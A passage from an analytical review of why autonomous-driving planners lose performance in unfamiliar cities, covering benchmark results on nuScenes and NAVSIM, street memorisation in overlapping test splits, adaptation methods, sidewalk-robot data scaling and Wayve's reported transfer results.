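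This reverses the asymmetry from nuScenes. The model trained in Boston scores no lower in Singapore than the local model, while the one trained in Singapore falls 28 points short of the local model in Boston. Naeinian and colleagues still call the move from Boston to Singapore harder in both benchmarks, because they compare each model's score in the new city with its score in the city where it was trained. Singapore is a hard test for every model in the table, including the one trained on all four cities. Its test set is also small, at 1.1 hours, and PDMS does not directly penalize driving on the wrong side of the road.

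Training in Boston gives the highest average score in unseen cities (56.8), and training in Singapore gives the lowest (48.9). These averages also need care, because each one leaves out the training city. Every model trained outside Las Vegas gets its best unseen-city score in Las Vegas, which counts towards the average for Boston but not the average for Las Vegas.

Self-supervised backbones gave mixed results here too. Without lidar, MAE backbones pretrained on nuScenes raised the average in unseen cities by more than 4 points after training in any of the three US cities, and by about 3 after training in Singapore. With lidar, after training in Singapore, all 12 backbones pretrained on nuScenes beat the supervised one in Singapore but did worse than it in the US cities, where their averages were between 25.7 and 43.7. This fits premise 1 quite well, since a model that relies more on local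 regularities can lose more performance when they change.

### Where the gap comes from

Boston and Singapore drive on opposite sides of the road. This can explain a gap between them, but not why one direction of transfer is harder, because the switch is equally large both ways. It also doesn't explain the size of the error in LAW, where the planner trained in Boston was already off by 3.55 m after one second in Singapore. A car needs longer than that to move into the wrong lane. More likely, the model got the speed badly wrong or its output failed altogether.

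The NAVSIM results give a rough upper estimate of how much performance drops when traffic drives on the other side of the road. The model trained in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, scores about 10 points lower than the model trained in Pittsburgh in both Las Vegas and Boston. Some of that gap may have other causes, because the Singapore model had 40% less training data and Singapore differs from US cities in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would mirror the Boston recordings left to right, which would turn them into left-hand traffic and change little else except the writing on signs.

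The evidence is stronger for the combined effect of driving side and road layout. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a simulator in which each car receives its own speed and goal, along with nearby lanes and vehicles, instead of camera images. A model trained to imitate human drivers in Boston reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios. They then adapted the model with a method called NOMAD, which builds a simulation from Singapore's map, speed limits and typical traffic density. Copies of the model control every car and learn by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour keeps the driving humanlike.

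After this practice the success rate was over 90%, although the model had received no recordings of people driving in Singapore. It had lacked experience of Singapore's roads, including the direction of traffic on them. This result is good evidence for premise 1, and it also shows that a developer can sometimes supply the missing situations without driving in the city. The experiment can't separate the effect of traffic side from that of layout, because the map contains both. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes planners' handling of unfamiliar urban layouts as under-explored and offers a benchmark for it.

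A new city also looks different, even where the traffic situation is familiar. Qian and colleagues measured the effect of appearance with a model that takes the lanes and vehicle positions from a Singapore recording and generates a new scene around them in the visual style of Boston. The model learns that style from unlabelled Boston images. Because the roads and traffic are still Singapore's, any improvement in Boston from training on these scenes should come from appearance.

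In Boston, a detector trained on data from both Boston and Singapore had a mean average precision of 16.5 out of 100, while one trained only in Singapore scored 10.2. This metric is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The score for segmentation, the task of labelling the road layout around the car, fell from 76.0 to 43.5. The error in UniAD's planned path rose much less, from 0.87 to 1.05 m. In the simple scenes that dominate nuScenes, a planned path can be nearly right even when perception is poor. Part of each loss is also due to the amount of training data, because the models trained on both cities had more than twice as many samples.

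Pretraining on the synthetic images recovered 46% of the loss in detection, 23% in segmentation and 35% in path error. When Qian and colleagues generated images in the style of Singapore instead, nearly two thirds of the gain in detection and segmentation disappeared, and path error became worse than with no synthetic images. So the look of the city matters for perception, but it accounts for only a minority of the segmentation loss, leaving much of the rest to be explained by layout, traffic side and the smaller quantity of data. The result for collisions is less convincing. CityGen cut the rate to 0.350%, below even that of the model trained on both cities, but ordinary image augmentation reached 0.353%.

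Vehicle size matters most when a system has to judge an object's dimensions. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) examined detectors that place a three-dimensional box around each car. Detectors trained on German data were much less accurate on American data, mainly because American cars are larger. Correcting for the average car size in the new region recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is an early example of a simple cause behind a transfer gap that looked like a general failure to cope with a new country. A detector that misjudges a car's length can also misjudge the space around it, although the effect on an end-to-end planner may be smaller.

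There is little evidence on signs and traffic rules. Rules can differ between cities in the same country. New York City, for example, bans right turns on red, which most of the United States allows. NOMAD's reward has no term for obeying signs, so its success rate does not measure whether the system obeys them. Wang and colleagues cite LLaDA, a system in which a language model reads the local traffic code and corrects plans that break it. They think this works for explicit rules but not for the effects of road geometry, which no code describes. Explicit rules are perhaps the easiest local difference to fix without new recordings, because a language model could learn the New York rule from a single sentence.

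The effect of driving habits is harder to isolate. Vasudevan and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, found significant differences in behaviour between the nuPlan cities. They also built a planner that adjusts to each city's traffic, but it needed recordings from new cities and generalised only modestly to them. Some habits probably follow from the roads, because NOMAD's driving became more like that of real Singapore drivers as it trained on the Singapore map. Its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

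### What adaptation recovers

If missing local experience causes the gap, some data from the target city should close it. Yasarla and colleagues tested this with RoCA, a method that stores reference scenes from training in 112 groups, each scene with a known safe path. For a new scene, a statistical model called a Gaussian process finds the most similar references and combines their paths. It also estimates the uncertainty of the result, which is high when no stored scene is similar. RoCA can be used to guide the driving model during training only, so it need not add computation in the car.

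The small SparseDrive model trained in Boston had an error of 0.90 m in Singapore. Using RoCA in training reduced this to 0.79 m without any Singapore data, and to 0.71 m with unlabelled Singapore images. When recordings of where people drove in Singapore were added, the error fell to 0.54 m with ordinary further training and 0.49 m with RoCA. The same planner had an error of 0.65 m when it was trained normally and tested on both cities together. Local data therefore closed the gap for this planner, as premise 2 would predict for local differences. Ordinary further training helped VAD much less, reducing its error from 1.25 to 1.19 m.

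The training method and the choice of samples mattered more than adding a small amount of Singapore data. After ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% of that data, the error hardly changed (0.89 m) and the collision rate rose slightly, from 0.17% to 0.20%. RoCA reached an error of 0.67 m with the same amount of data by selecting the samples with the highest uncertainty.

Fang and colleagues instead adapt the network while the car drives, changing about 0.1% of its parameters on average. Their method favours changes that make perception more confident and bring the position predicted a moment earlier closer to where the car actually went. It rejects any change that widens this gap. In the three Singapore districts, this removed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error and 8% to 46% of the increase in collisions.

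The Boston model was also tested on Singapore scenes with strong interaction between road users, which made up less than 5% of the test data. Its path error there was 0.84 m, lower than in any of the three districts as a whole, but its collision rate was 1.15%, more than double that of the worst district. Path error can therefore be lower where collisions are more frequent. The sample is too small to support much more than that, since the model collided less often when artificial fog was added to the same scenes.

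### From small datasets to industrial systems

A network trained on two hours of driving in one city is far from a commercial system. Its training data may include only a few roundabouts or night-time junctions, so some of its apparent failure to handle Singapore may be a failure to learn driving in general. More data from one city doesn't remove the problem, at least at the size of NAVSIM. The Las Vegas model was trained on six times as much data as the Boston model, but was only 1.5 points better in Pittsburgh and 3.8 points better in Singapore.

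Industrial developers start with far more data from many countries. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve's system came close to its UK performance in the United States after training on 500 additional hours of US data, collected over eight weeks. The new data included American signs, right turns on red and driving on the right. Five hundred hours is a small amount for a carmaker but more than 200 times the Boston training set in nuScenes. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the system drove in Japan without a map on the first day, and that a month of local data then doubled its score on an internal metric.

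These accounts suggest that a system trained on a large, varied dataset drives worse in a new city but doesn't fail there. Some gap remains, since a month in Japan still helped so much. Wang and colleagues interpret Wayve's results similarly, arguing that large models can transfer to cities similar enough to their training data but still need local recordings for cities with distinctly different traffic. The tenfold error in LAW is therefore a poor guide to commercial systems, but the causes of the gap probably still affect them, though less so where the training data already covers those causes.

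It also matters how unfamiliar the new cities are to the model. Slides by Simone Fabris about Wayve's 500-city tour separate cities that were absent from the training data, such as Varese in Italy, from cities with a little data from partners, such as Seattle. The two groups made up 14% and 47% of the cities, so at most 47% were entirely new to the model. Even a city absent from the training data may closely resemble one that was included. A drive through Varese, for example, is a weaker test of transfer if the model has already trained on the towns around it.

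## Whether benchmark scores reflect new places or remembered ones

Varese was at least absent from Wayve's training data. Many academic benchmarks are less strict and test a model on the same streets it trained on. Suppose a parked lorry hides the far side of a junction. A model trained on earlier drives through that junction can recognise the surrounding buildings and use the lane layout it learned to plan a good turn. It hasn't learned the layout of a new city's streets, so its benchmark score overstates how well it will drive there.

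A model can predict the layout of a road in three ways. *Street memory* is recall of one specific spot and doesn't help anywhere else. *City familiarity* is knowledge of a city's patterns, such as the usual lane widths and markings in Pittsburgh, and helps on any street there and perhaps in similar cities. *Layout perception* is working out where the road goes from current sensor data, which is the skill a car needs in a new city. Researchers can separate these by choosing which places to leave out of training. Testing on unseen streets in a familiar city rules out street memory, and testing in an unseen city also rules out familiarity with that city.

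### Overlap in mapping benchmarks

The problem is well known in online mapping, the task of drawing the lanes, kerbs and crossings around a car from its sensor data. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 84% of the validation locations in nuScenes also appear in its training set. For Argoverse 2 the figure was 54%. The official nuScenes split was meant for object detection, where repeated streets matter less because the cars and pedestrians change between drives. Lane lines stay where they are, so a mapping model can memorise the map of each place.

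In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured how much scores rise when a model is tested on streets it was trained on. On Argoverse 2, the mapping model MapTRv2 had a mean average precision of 65.3 on the original split, 55.2 on unseen streets in the same cities, and 45.5 on average in unseen cities. The test scenes differ between these figures, but training on the same streets and training in the same city each seem to add roughly ten points. On nuScenes, which covers less than a third of the area of Argoverse 2, the same model's score fell from 72.7 on the original split to 26.2 on unseen streets.

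The researchers also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on unseen streets. The extra frames showed the same roads at shorter intervals, so they mostly improved the model's memory of those roads. A developer who looked only at the original split would have concluded that more data helped a lot.

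Mapping researchers have since moved to geographically disjoint splits, though not completely. *MapLightning* (2026) uses one by default. *PredMapNet* (2026) reports results on disjoint splits but still compares its own components on the overlapping split. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports results on both kinds and finds that at least 88% of the samples in the original nuScenes validation set lie in areas already covered in training. Planning researchers reacted more slowly, perhaps because a planner outputs only a path, which makes a remembered map harder to notice.

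### Planners on streets they have and haven't seen

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, November 2026) reports that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM lie within 4 m of a training scene. Its new split assigns whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing, which cuts the overlap to 0.2%. All four cities still appear in every set, so a model trained on the new split has not seen the test streets but has seen other parts of the same cities.

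The test sets of the two splits differ in difficulty. A baseline that receives only the car's own motion, and so can't recognise any place, scored 2.3 points higher on the disjoint split than on the original. Poh and colleagues therefore compared both versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original split had usually seen other drives through the same spot, while the version trained on the disjoint split had not.

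They tested three planners that use sensor data. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third, DrivoR, which compresses the images from four cameras into a short numerical summary, generates many possible paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score. The table shows PDMS on the shared scenes.

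| Planner | Original split | Disjoint split | Loss | Loss where a training drive passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| No sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns, which divide the scenes by whether a training drive in the original split passed within 5 m in nearly the same direction, are the best evidence that the models remember streets. Models trained on the original split don't lead at the 1,172 scenes with no such drive, as they should if that split were simply better training material. LTF trained on the original split even does worse there, which Poh and colleagues attribute to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. The mix of cities doesn't explain the contrast between the two columns, because it also appears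 within Singapore and within Pittsburgh for all three planners that use sensors.

Most of the loss comes from scenes that score 0. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the average of the other scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. Leaving the road was the largest cause for both. Some of these failures are less serious than a score of 0 suggests, because DrivoR lost most of its points by straying less than half a metre off the road. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, LTF and DiffusionDrive planned paths a few decimetres too far to the left, and their scores fell from 98 to 0. A real car gets new images many times a second, so it might correct such an error.

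DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, and about 65% of the map area was hidden from the sensors. Poh and colleagues scored the maps by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true road by their combined area. DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 on hidden road and 0.66 on visible road with the original split, but 0.48 and 0.54 with the disjoint split. Neither planner uses earlier frames, so neither could have drawn the hidden road from a view captured a moment before.

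Imitating drivers is apparently enough to make a network learn particular streets, even without the mapping task. When Poh and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF without that task, the difference between the splits stayed at about 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and grew from 3.5 to 5.8 for LTF. DrivoR, which has no mapping task, still lost 3.4 points.

The planners kept the same ranking, but the margins between their scores changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. A new method can therefore score higher on NAVSIM partly by memorising streets better. Memorising may also explain some of the transfer gaps between single-city models, and some of the lead of the model trained on all four cities, if those tests kept NAVSIM's usual split.

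Poh and colleagues also tested the SparseDrive planner on nuScenes. On a disjoint split, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. This comparison is weaker because the test scenes also changed. SparseDrive's object detection score fell too, from 41.8 to 32.8. Remembering streets should help little with detection, so the new test scenes may be harder.

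### Driving from memory alone

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, examined how much of a benchmark score depends on seeing the current traffic. They modified DrivoR to receive no camera images from the test scene. The resulting planner, MemoryDrivoR, uses the car's position to retrieve up to ten stored summaries of camera images from training drives within 20 m. It also receives the car's current speed and acceleration and a command such as "turn left". These inputs can show that there is a crossing ahead and that the street is often busy, but not whether anyone is on the crossing now.

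The evaluation used several benchmarks. NAVSIM's second version adds a stage with artificial images. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with 220 routes built around encounters with other road users. RealEngine turns NAVSIM scenes into short closed-loop drives and adds road users to them for its safety tests.

| Input besides the car's own motion | NAVSIM | NAVSIM, second version | Bench2Drive driving score | RealEngine, closed loop | RealEngine, safety tests |
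|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 53.8 |
| Memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 55.1 | 39.2 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, driving with memories scores almost as well as driving with cameras. On the first version, even a single stored memory per scene gives a score of 89.8, and a detailed map in place of memories gives 86.6. Löwens and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the car's initial motion often reveals what the human driver was doing, so a car that is already braking for a red light only has to keep braking for the next four seconds. Second, MemoryDrivoR drives cautiously where traffic is usually dense, so it makes somewhat less progress but avoids most collisions.

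Neither advantage helps much on Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer. MemoryDrivoR completed only 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. It scored much lower than DrivoR in encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and when other cars cut in or braked hard. In RealEngine's safety tests, it did worse than the version with neither cameras nor memories, although there are only 21 of these tests. But longer tests alone don't guarantee a large gap between MemoryDrivoR and DrivoR. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark whose nuScenes routes are mostly straight, MemoryDrivoR scored 32.2 against DrivoR's 36.4 in episodes of up to 56 seconds.

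A memory from last month can't contain a police officer who is waving traffic through a red light today, yet a planner that could never see the officer still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a planner can handle globally rare events. A disjoint split wouldn't change that, since a planner could still do well by perceiving only the road layout.

MemoryDrivoR's success shows that knowing the layout is nearly enough for a high score, but not that ordinary planners rely on street memory, since a planner with cameras may see the layout as it drives. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) tested how much place knowledge helps planners that still have cameras by giving them Google Street View images of the route ahead, which an operator could also collect before entering a new city. On NAVSIM's second version, this raised LTF's score by 31%, from 24.7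 to 32.4, but DrivoR's by only 1.4%, from 48.9 to 49.6. DrivoR may perceive the layout well enough without the images, but it may also have remembered the streets, because it trained on the usual overlapping split.

### The Pittsburgh hold-out

Löwens and colleagues tested this by training the camera-based DrivoR once on all four NAVSIM cities and once without Pittsburgh, then running both versions on the Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIM's second version. The model scored 39.0 when its training included Pittsburgh and 42.7 when it didn't. They did the same with two simulated towns in Bench2Drive, where the driving score hardly changed (61.0 with the towns in training and 61.2 without). They conclude that memorised geography is "an unlikely primary explanation" for DrivoR's performance.

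Poh and colleagues repeated the hold-out with DiffusionDrive and LTF, using the recorded scenes of NAVSIM's first and second versions separately, and found large drops.

| Planner | Test | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR (Löwens and colleagues) | Second version, recorded and artificial scenes | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| DiffusionDrive (Poh and colleagues) | First version | 85.8 | 75.0 |
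| LTF (Poh and colleagues) | First version | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| DiffusionDrive (Poh and colleagues) | Second version, recorded scenes only | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| LTF (Poh and colleagues) | Second version, recorded scenes only | 62.3 | 46.4 |

In the first version, both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The baseline without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so perhaps a third of the planners' drop there is unrelated to recognising places.

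The scores in the table use different metrics. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. A planner first plans from a recorded scene, then from artificial images of the scene from places the car might have reached four seconds later, including positions up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path. Other vehicles react to the car in both stages, whereas in the tests by Poh and colleagues they repeat their recorded movements. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

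Because the two scores are multiplied, a loss on recorded scenes can be hidden in the combined score only if the planner improves on the artificial ones. If removing Pittsburgh had cut DrivoR's score on recorded scenes by 10%, its score on artificial scenes would have had to rise by roughly 22% to produce the reported result. That could happen if a planner that remembers streets tries to follow the path of earlier drives and performs poorly when it starts 2 m to one side of it, but nobody has shown this.

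Poor image quality is a less likely explanation. When Cao and colleagues re-rendered the recorded scenes from their original viewpoints, LTF's score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, compared with 44.2 when the scenes were rendered from shifted positions.

The disagreement seems to come mainly from the test rather than the choice of planner, although the evidence is one training run per split. The planner could still matter, because DrivoR starts from a pretrained image model that its training changes only lightly, which may make it less able to memorize streets. But when Poh and colleagues trained DrivoR on their disjoint split and tested it on recorded scenes in Pittsburgh, it lost 9.1 points where a training drive had passed and 1.4 elsewhere, even though it had trained on other parts of the city.

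Chance may also have affected the results, because the second version has only 174 recorded scenes from Pittsburgh, taken from 19 drives. DiffusionDrive's score dropped 19.4 points on these scenes, with a 95% interval of 12.0 to 28.9. Löwens and colleagues give no interval for DrivoR, whose rise of 3.7 points could easily be noise. The training sets may also have differed, since Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the data after removing Pittsburgh, while Poh and colleagues kept 91%. The Bench2Drive hold-out adds little evidence about real streets, because simulated towns probably resemble each other more than real cities do.

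The two positions can both be right. Löwens and colleagues deny only that street memory is the primary explanation for DrivoR's performance, and DrivoR does still score 89.7 on the disjoint split, down from 93.2. Poh and colleagues make a good case that street memory adds several points on recorded scenes, which is about the gap between many of the leading planners.

Holding out Pittsburgh also can't separate the effect of remembering particular streets from the effect of knowing the city, because it removes both. The disjoint split removes the test streets from training but keeps the rest of Pittsburgh. Under that split, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points and LTF lost 7.7 on Pittsburgh streets that the original training drives had covered, so familiarity with the rest of the city didn't make up for the missing streets. These losses can't be subtracted from the hold-out losses to isolate the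 effect of knowing the city, because the two tests use different scenes.

A better experiment would train DrivoR and LTF several times on each of three datasets of equal size. One would include the Pittsburgh test streets, another would include other parts of Pittsburgh but not those streets, and the third would leave out the city. Researchers would then test every model on the same Pittsburgh scenes, using recorded images, artificial images from the same viewpoint, and artificial images from shifted positions, and report each score separately. They would have to leave out DiffusionDrive because the artificial scenes have no lidar data.

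If removing the test streets from training lowers both planners' scores except from shifted positions, the planners do remember streets, but that memory helps only along the usual path. If it lowers LTF's scores from all positions and DrivoR's from none, the disagreement comes from the difference between the planners. Any further drop after removing the rest of Pittsburgh would measure how much familiarity with the city helps. A much easier first step would be for Löwens and colleagues to publish separate scores on recorded and artificial scenes for the two DrivoR models they have already trained.

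## More places compared with more hours of data

If a planner memorizes streets, another recording of the same street does little to help it drive elsewhere. If Premise 2 is correct and data from more places supplies the missing situations, a recording from somewhere new should help more. This is hard to check with ordinary datasets because developers who add cities nearly always add hours too. A fair test keeps the total hours fixed and spreads them over more places.

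Public driving data is poorly suited to comparing more places with more hours. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) points out that even the large industry datasets cover only a few cities or regions, and that research on driving in new cities mostly reuses them. Testing dozens of weak models in real traffic would also be dangerous. The most thorough comparison therefore comes from small robots that drive on sidewalks.

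### Sidewalk robots in 35 countries

In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a game in which members of the public steer real robots over the internet. Each robot stays near its home base, so the recordings fall into clusters. The team linked any two recordings made less than 100 m apart and called each linked cluster a location. They discarded stretches where the robot stood still or a sensor reading was missing, which reduced about 8,000 hours of raw driving to 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries.

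The models learned to imitate the players. Each one received a camera image and the distance and direction to a goal, with no map, and produced speed and steering commands for the next second. At first the models drove straight ahead unless they were about to hit something, because most of the recorded driving was straight. Even ordinary turns were too uncommon to have much effect on the average loss. The team fixed this by giving turns up to ten times as much weight in training.

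Suomela and colleagues tested the models on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, and removed all training data from within 95 km of any test site. The four routes were each 250 to 400 m long and had 30 segments in total. Every model drove each route three times. A model failed a segment if it got stuck after a collision, strayed too far to recover, or forced the operator to step in to prevent harm. The tests covered 125 km in total and took 120 hours.

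For the main comparison, the team trained 21 models on different combinations of locations and hours per location. With the total held at 128 hours, models trained on more locations generally failed less often. Adding hours from each location without adding locations made almost no difference. Extra hours seem to have stopped helping by about 2 hours per location, so the experiment largely missed the range where they still help. The benefit of extra locations showed no sign of running out at 64, the largest number in the comparison.

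The trend had one clear exception. Models trained on one set of eight locations kept spinning in circles on the Kenyan route, and the problem went away when the team added more locations. Suomela and colleagues suspect that data quality varied between locations. Training on only a few locations can evidently produce a bad model if those locations are a poor selection, which is another reason to use many.

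The individual results are noisy. Each model attempted 90 segments, so a failure rate of 40% would have a 95% interval of about ten points either way, or wider if repeated runs on one route tend to fail at the same spots. Doubling the locations should cut a 40% failure rate by only about six points. A comparison of two models could easily fail to show a drop that small, so the evidence is the trend across all the models.

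A location in this study is also much smaller than a city. It is the area around one robot's base, where players drove roughly the same route repeatedly, so the extra hours were mostly repeats. A car fleet that spends more time in Boston normally reaches new streets too. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that new places help more than repeats of old ones, but much weaker evidence that ten cities help more than ten times as many streets in one city. The small benefit of the extra Las Vegas data in NAVSIM suggests that more cities would help more, but the Las Vegas and Boston models also differed in which city they had learned from.

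### The cost of each further cut in failures

Suomela and colleagues fitted a power law to the models trained on 128 hours. With *L* for the number of training locations, it is

$$\text{failure rate} \propto L^{-0.229}$$

Doubling the number of locations, *L*, multiplies the failure rate by 2<sup>−0.229</sup>, or 0.85, a cut of about 15%. Dividing the failure rate by *r* requires *r*<sup>1/0.229</sup>, or roughly *r*<sup>4.4</sup>, times as many locations.

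| Cut in failures | Times as many locations | Total, starting from 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 128 |
| 50% | 21 | 1,300 |
| 75% | 425 | 27,000 |
| 90% | 23,000 | 1.5 million |

Every total in the table is extrapolated beyond the range of the comparison. The formula also sets no lower limit on failures, so the true totals are higher if some failures have nothing to do with missing places, as is probably the case. The most common failure of the model trained on all the data was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn or not turning around when the goal changed. Suomela and colleagues suspect two causes. One is errors in the robot's recorded direction, which a better compass might reduce more than a thousand new locations would. The other is the model's inability to plan far ahead.

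Adding places would also cost less if developers could pick the most useful ones instead of taking whatever comes next. The spinning robots suggest that some places help much more than others, although nobody on the team could predict which ones.

An exponent of 0.229 is close to what the memorising learner described earlier would show if the frequencies of situations followed a power law with *a* around 1.3. This could be a coincidence, because many mechanisms produce similar curves over such a short range. If it isn't, a new place helps mostly through the particular situations it contains, and less by improving a general skill that grows with variety.

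The study supports premise 2 for the ordinary variety of streets, but it doesn't test the premise for events that are rare everywhere, which are the long tail that matters for cars. Each model drove only 3 to 5 km in total, and the one trained on all the data needed help about once every 116 m, for everyday failures. The study also left out interventions caused by people harassing the robot and those made as a precaution when it had to yield to a vehicle. This was fair in a study of navigation, but it excluded some of the stranger encounters.

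### Twenty-five hours from the test site

Suomela and colleagues also measured what local data adds to a large and varied dataset. They trained one model on 3,600 hours from 153 locations, none near a test site, and another on the same data plus 25 hours from each of the four test sites. As a baseline, they trained a separate small model for each site on its 25 hours alone.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance to first failure |
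|---|---|---|
| 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| 153 other locations and all four test sites | 0.67 | 123 m |
| One test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The small local models did worst. They tended to repeat the route in their training data regardless of the goal, and the one for Botswana only drove straight and never completed a segment. Varied data from elsewhere was clearly better than a little local data on its own.

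The two large models had similar success rates, but local data nearly doubled the distance to the first failure. Suomela and colleagues' conclusion that varied data can "largely remove the need for collecting demonstrations in the deployment environment" therefore seems too strong. However, each distance is an average over just 12 runs, and the drop in interventions alone would lengthen the average gap between interventions by only 28%. The rest of the increase depends on where along the route the failures happened, and some of it may be luck.

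The 22% drop in interventions is a better measure of the local data's value. A hundred hours of that data, from four places, achieved this reduction. On the fitted curve, a developer would need about three times as many locations to match it, or some 300 more than the 153. This comparison treats interventions and failed segments as interchangeable, which they nearly are.

Part of that value probably came from memorizing the test streets, since the local data at three of the four sites included drives along the test route. Such memorization is useful for a delivery robot or a taxi that works the same streets every day. But the figures don't show how much 25 hours of data from one neighbourhood would help in the next.

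### Two tests with driving data

In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) used data recorded by cars to try to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The model receives the positions, speeds and headings of the recording car and the 20 nearest road users over 30 moments. It predicts an internal description of the next 20 moments, but doesn't drive. The *surprise score* is the squared difference between this prediction and the description the model computes from what actually happened. A low score means that the scene went much as the model predicted.

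Jaiswal trained versions of this model on nuPlan, Argoverse 2, or a mixture, and scored them all on 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenes that none had trained on.

| Training data | Scenarios | Training runs | Mean surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 3 | 0.273 |
| Mixture | 63,000 | 3 | 0.228 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 1 | 0.264 |
| Mixture | 263,000 | 3 | 0.236 |

The model trained on the mixture had 16.5% less surprise than the model trained on the same number of nuPlan scenarios, a difference larger than the variation between runs. Jaiswal attributes this to geographic diversity, but a simpler explanation is that most of the mixture came from the same dataset as the test. The mixture is a random sample from a pool in which 76% of the scenarios come from Argoverse 2, the test dataset, so about 48,000 of its 63,000 scenarios do too. The nuPlan training set had none. Training on Argoverse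 2 should improve any model's results on that dataset, whether or not variety helps, because the training and test scenarios share cities and were recorded and processed in the same way.

The label "one geography" doesn't fit nuPlan either. Its four cities are in two countries that drive on opposite sides of the road, so in that respect it is more varied than Argoverse 2, whose cities are all in the United States.

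The model trained only on Argoverse 2 offers possible evidence against this objection. It had more data from the matching source than the model trained on the small mixture but scored worse, as one would expect if adding nuPlan helped. But this result comes from a single run, and training became unstable after about 30 passes through the data. Jaiswal used the best version from before that point, did not tune the learning rate, and calls the figure a reference point "rather than a robust finding".

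The large mixture did no better than the small one, despite having more than four times as much data. This could mean that more data adds little, or that the score fails to track how good the model is. The second possibility is a concern because each model measures surprise in its own internal description, and training gives different models different scales. A model that described every scene identically would have a surprise of zero. A gap of 16.5% between two models is hard to interpret unless their scores are put on a common scale. Jaiswal acknowledges that surprise is a stand-in and that nobody has yet tested these models on planning or detection.

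Qian and colleagues provide a comparison that is easier to interpret, although they designed CityGen for another purpose. They reduced the amount of real Singapore data and kept the Boston-style synthetic images. With a fifth of the real data, the detector scored 11.2 in Boston, against 10.2 for a detector trained on all the real data and no synthetic images. Variety in appearance therefore helped the detector more than five times as much data from one city. Planning was better with all the real data and no synthetic images, with a path error of 1.05 m, against 1.15 m with a fifth of the real data and the synthetic images. The images change only how a scene looks, so they add little that a planner needs to learn.

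A proper version of Jaiswal's test is now possible. NVIDIA offers 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, an average of about 70 hours per country and 40 minutes per city. Researchers could train one planner on 60 hours from one of 24 countries and another on 60 hours spread over all 24, then test both in the 25th. Repeating this with different single countries would show whether variety helps or whether some countries make better training data.

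### What Wayve gained from each new country

Wayve has more varied data than any academic group and has tested transfer for longer than most. Virgin's *Wayve tests autonomous cars in new cities* reports that in September 2021 Wayve took a model trained in London to Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester for three weeks, without any data from those cities. The United States was a harder test because traffic there drives on the right.

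EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives the most detailed account of the American results. The model's performance "lagged initially" when it had no American data. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after 500 hours, with both gains apparently measured from the same starting point. Pass rates on American manoeuvres such as four-way stops and right turns on red also rose as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours.

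If a 40-fold improvement brought the model roughly level with its UK performance, it was around 40 times worse when it arrived in the US. Wayve has not said what the metric counts, and we can't tell from a ratio whether the model started at one intervention per mile or one per hundred. Still, the company's own figures imply that in late 2024 a model trained on plenty of British driving transferred badly to American roads before it had local data.

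The model also recovered quickly, becoming eight times better when the data went from 100 to 500 hours. Doubling the number of locations cut the sidewalk robots' failures by only 15%, but the two results don't conflict because they measure different things. Right turns on red and traffic on the right come up on almost every American drive, so a few hundred hours contain thousands of examples. Data from a random new place elsewhere in the world includes the American rules only by chance.

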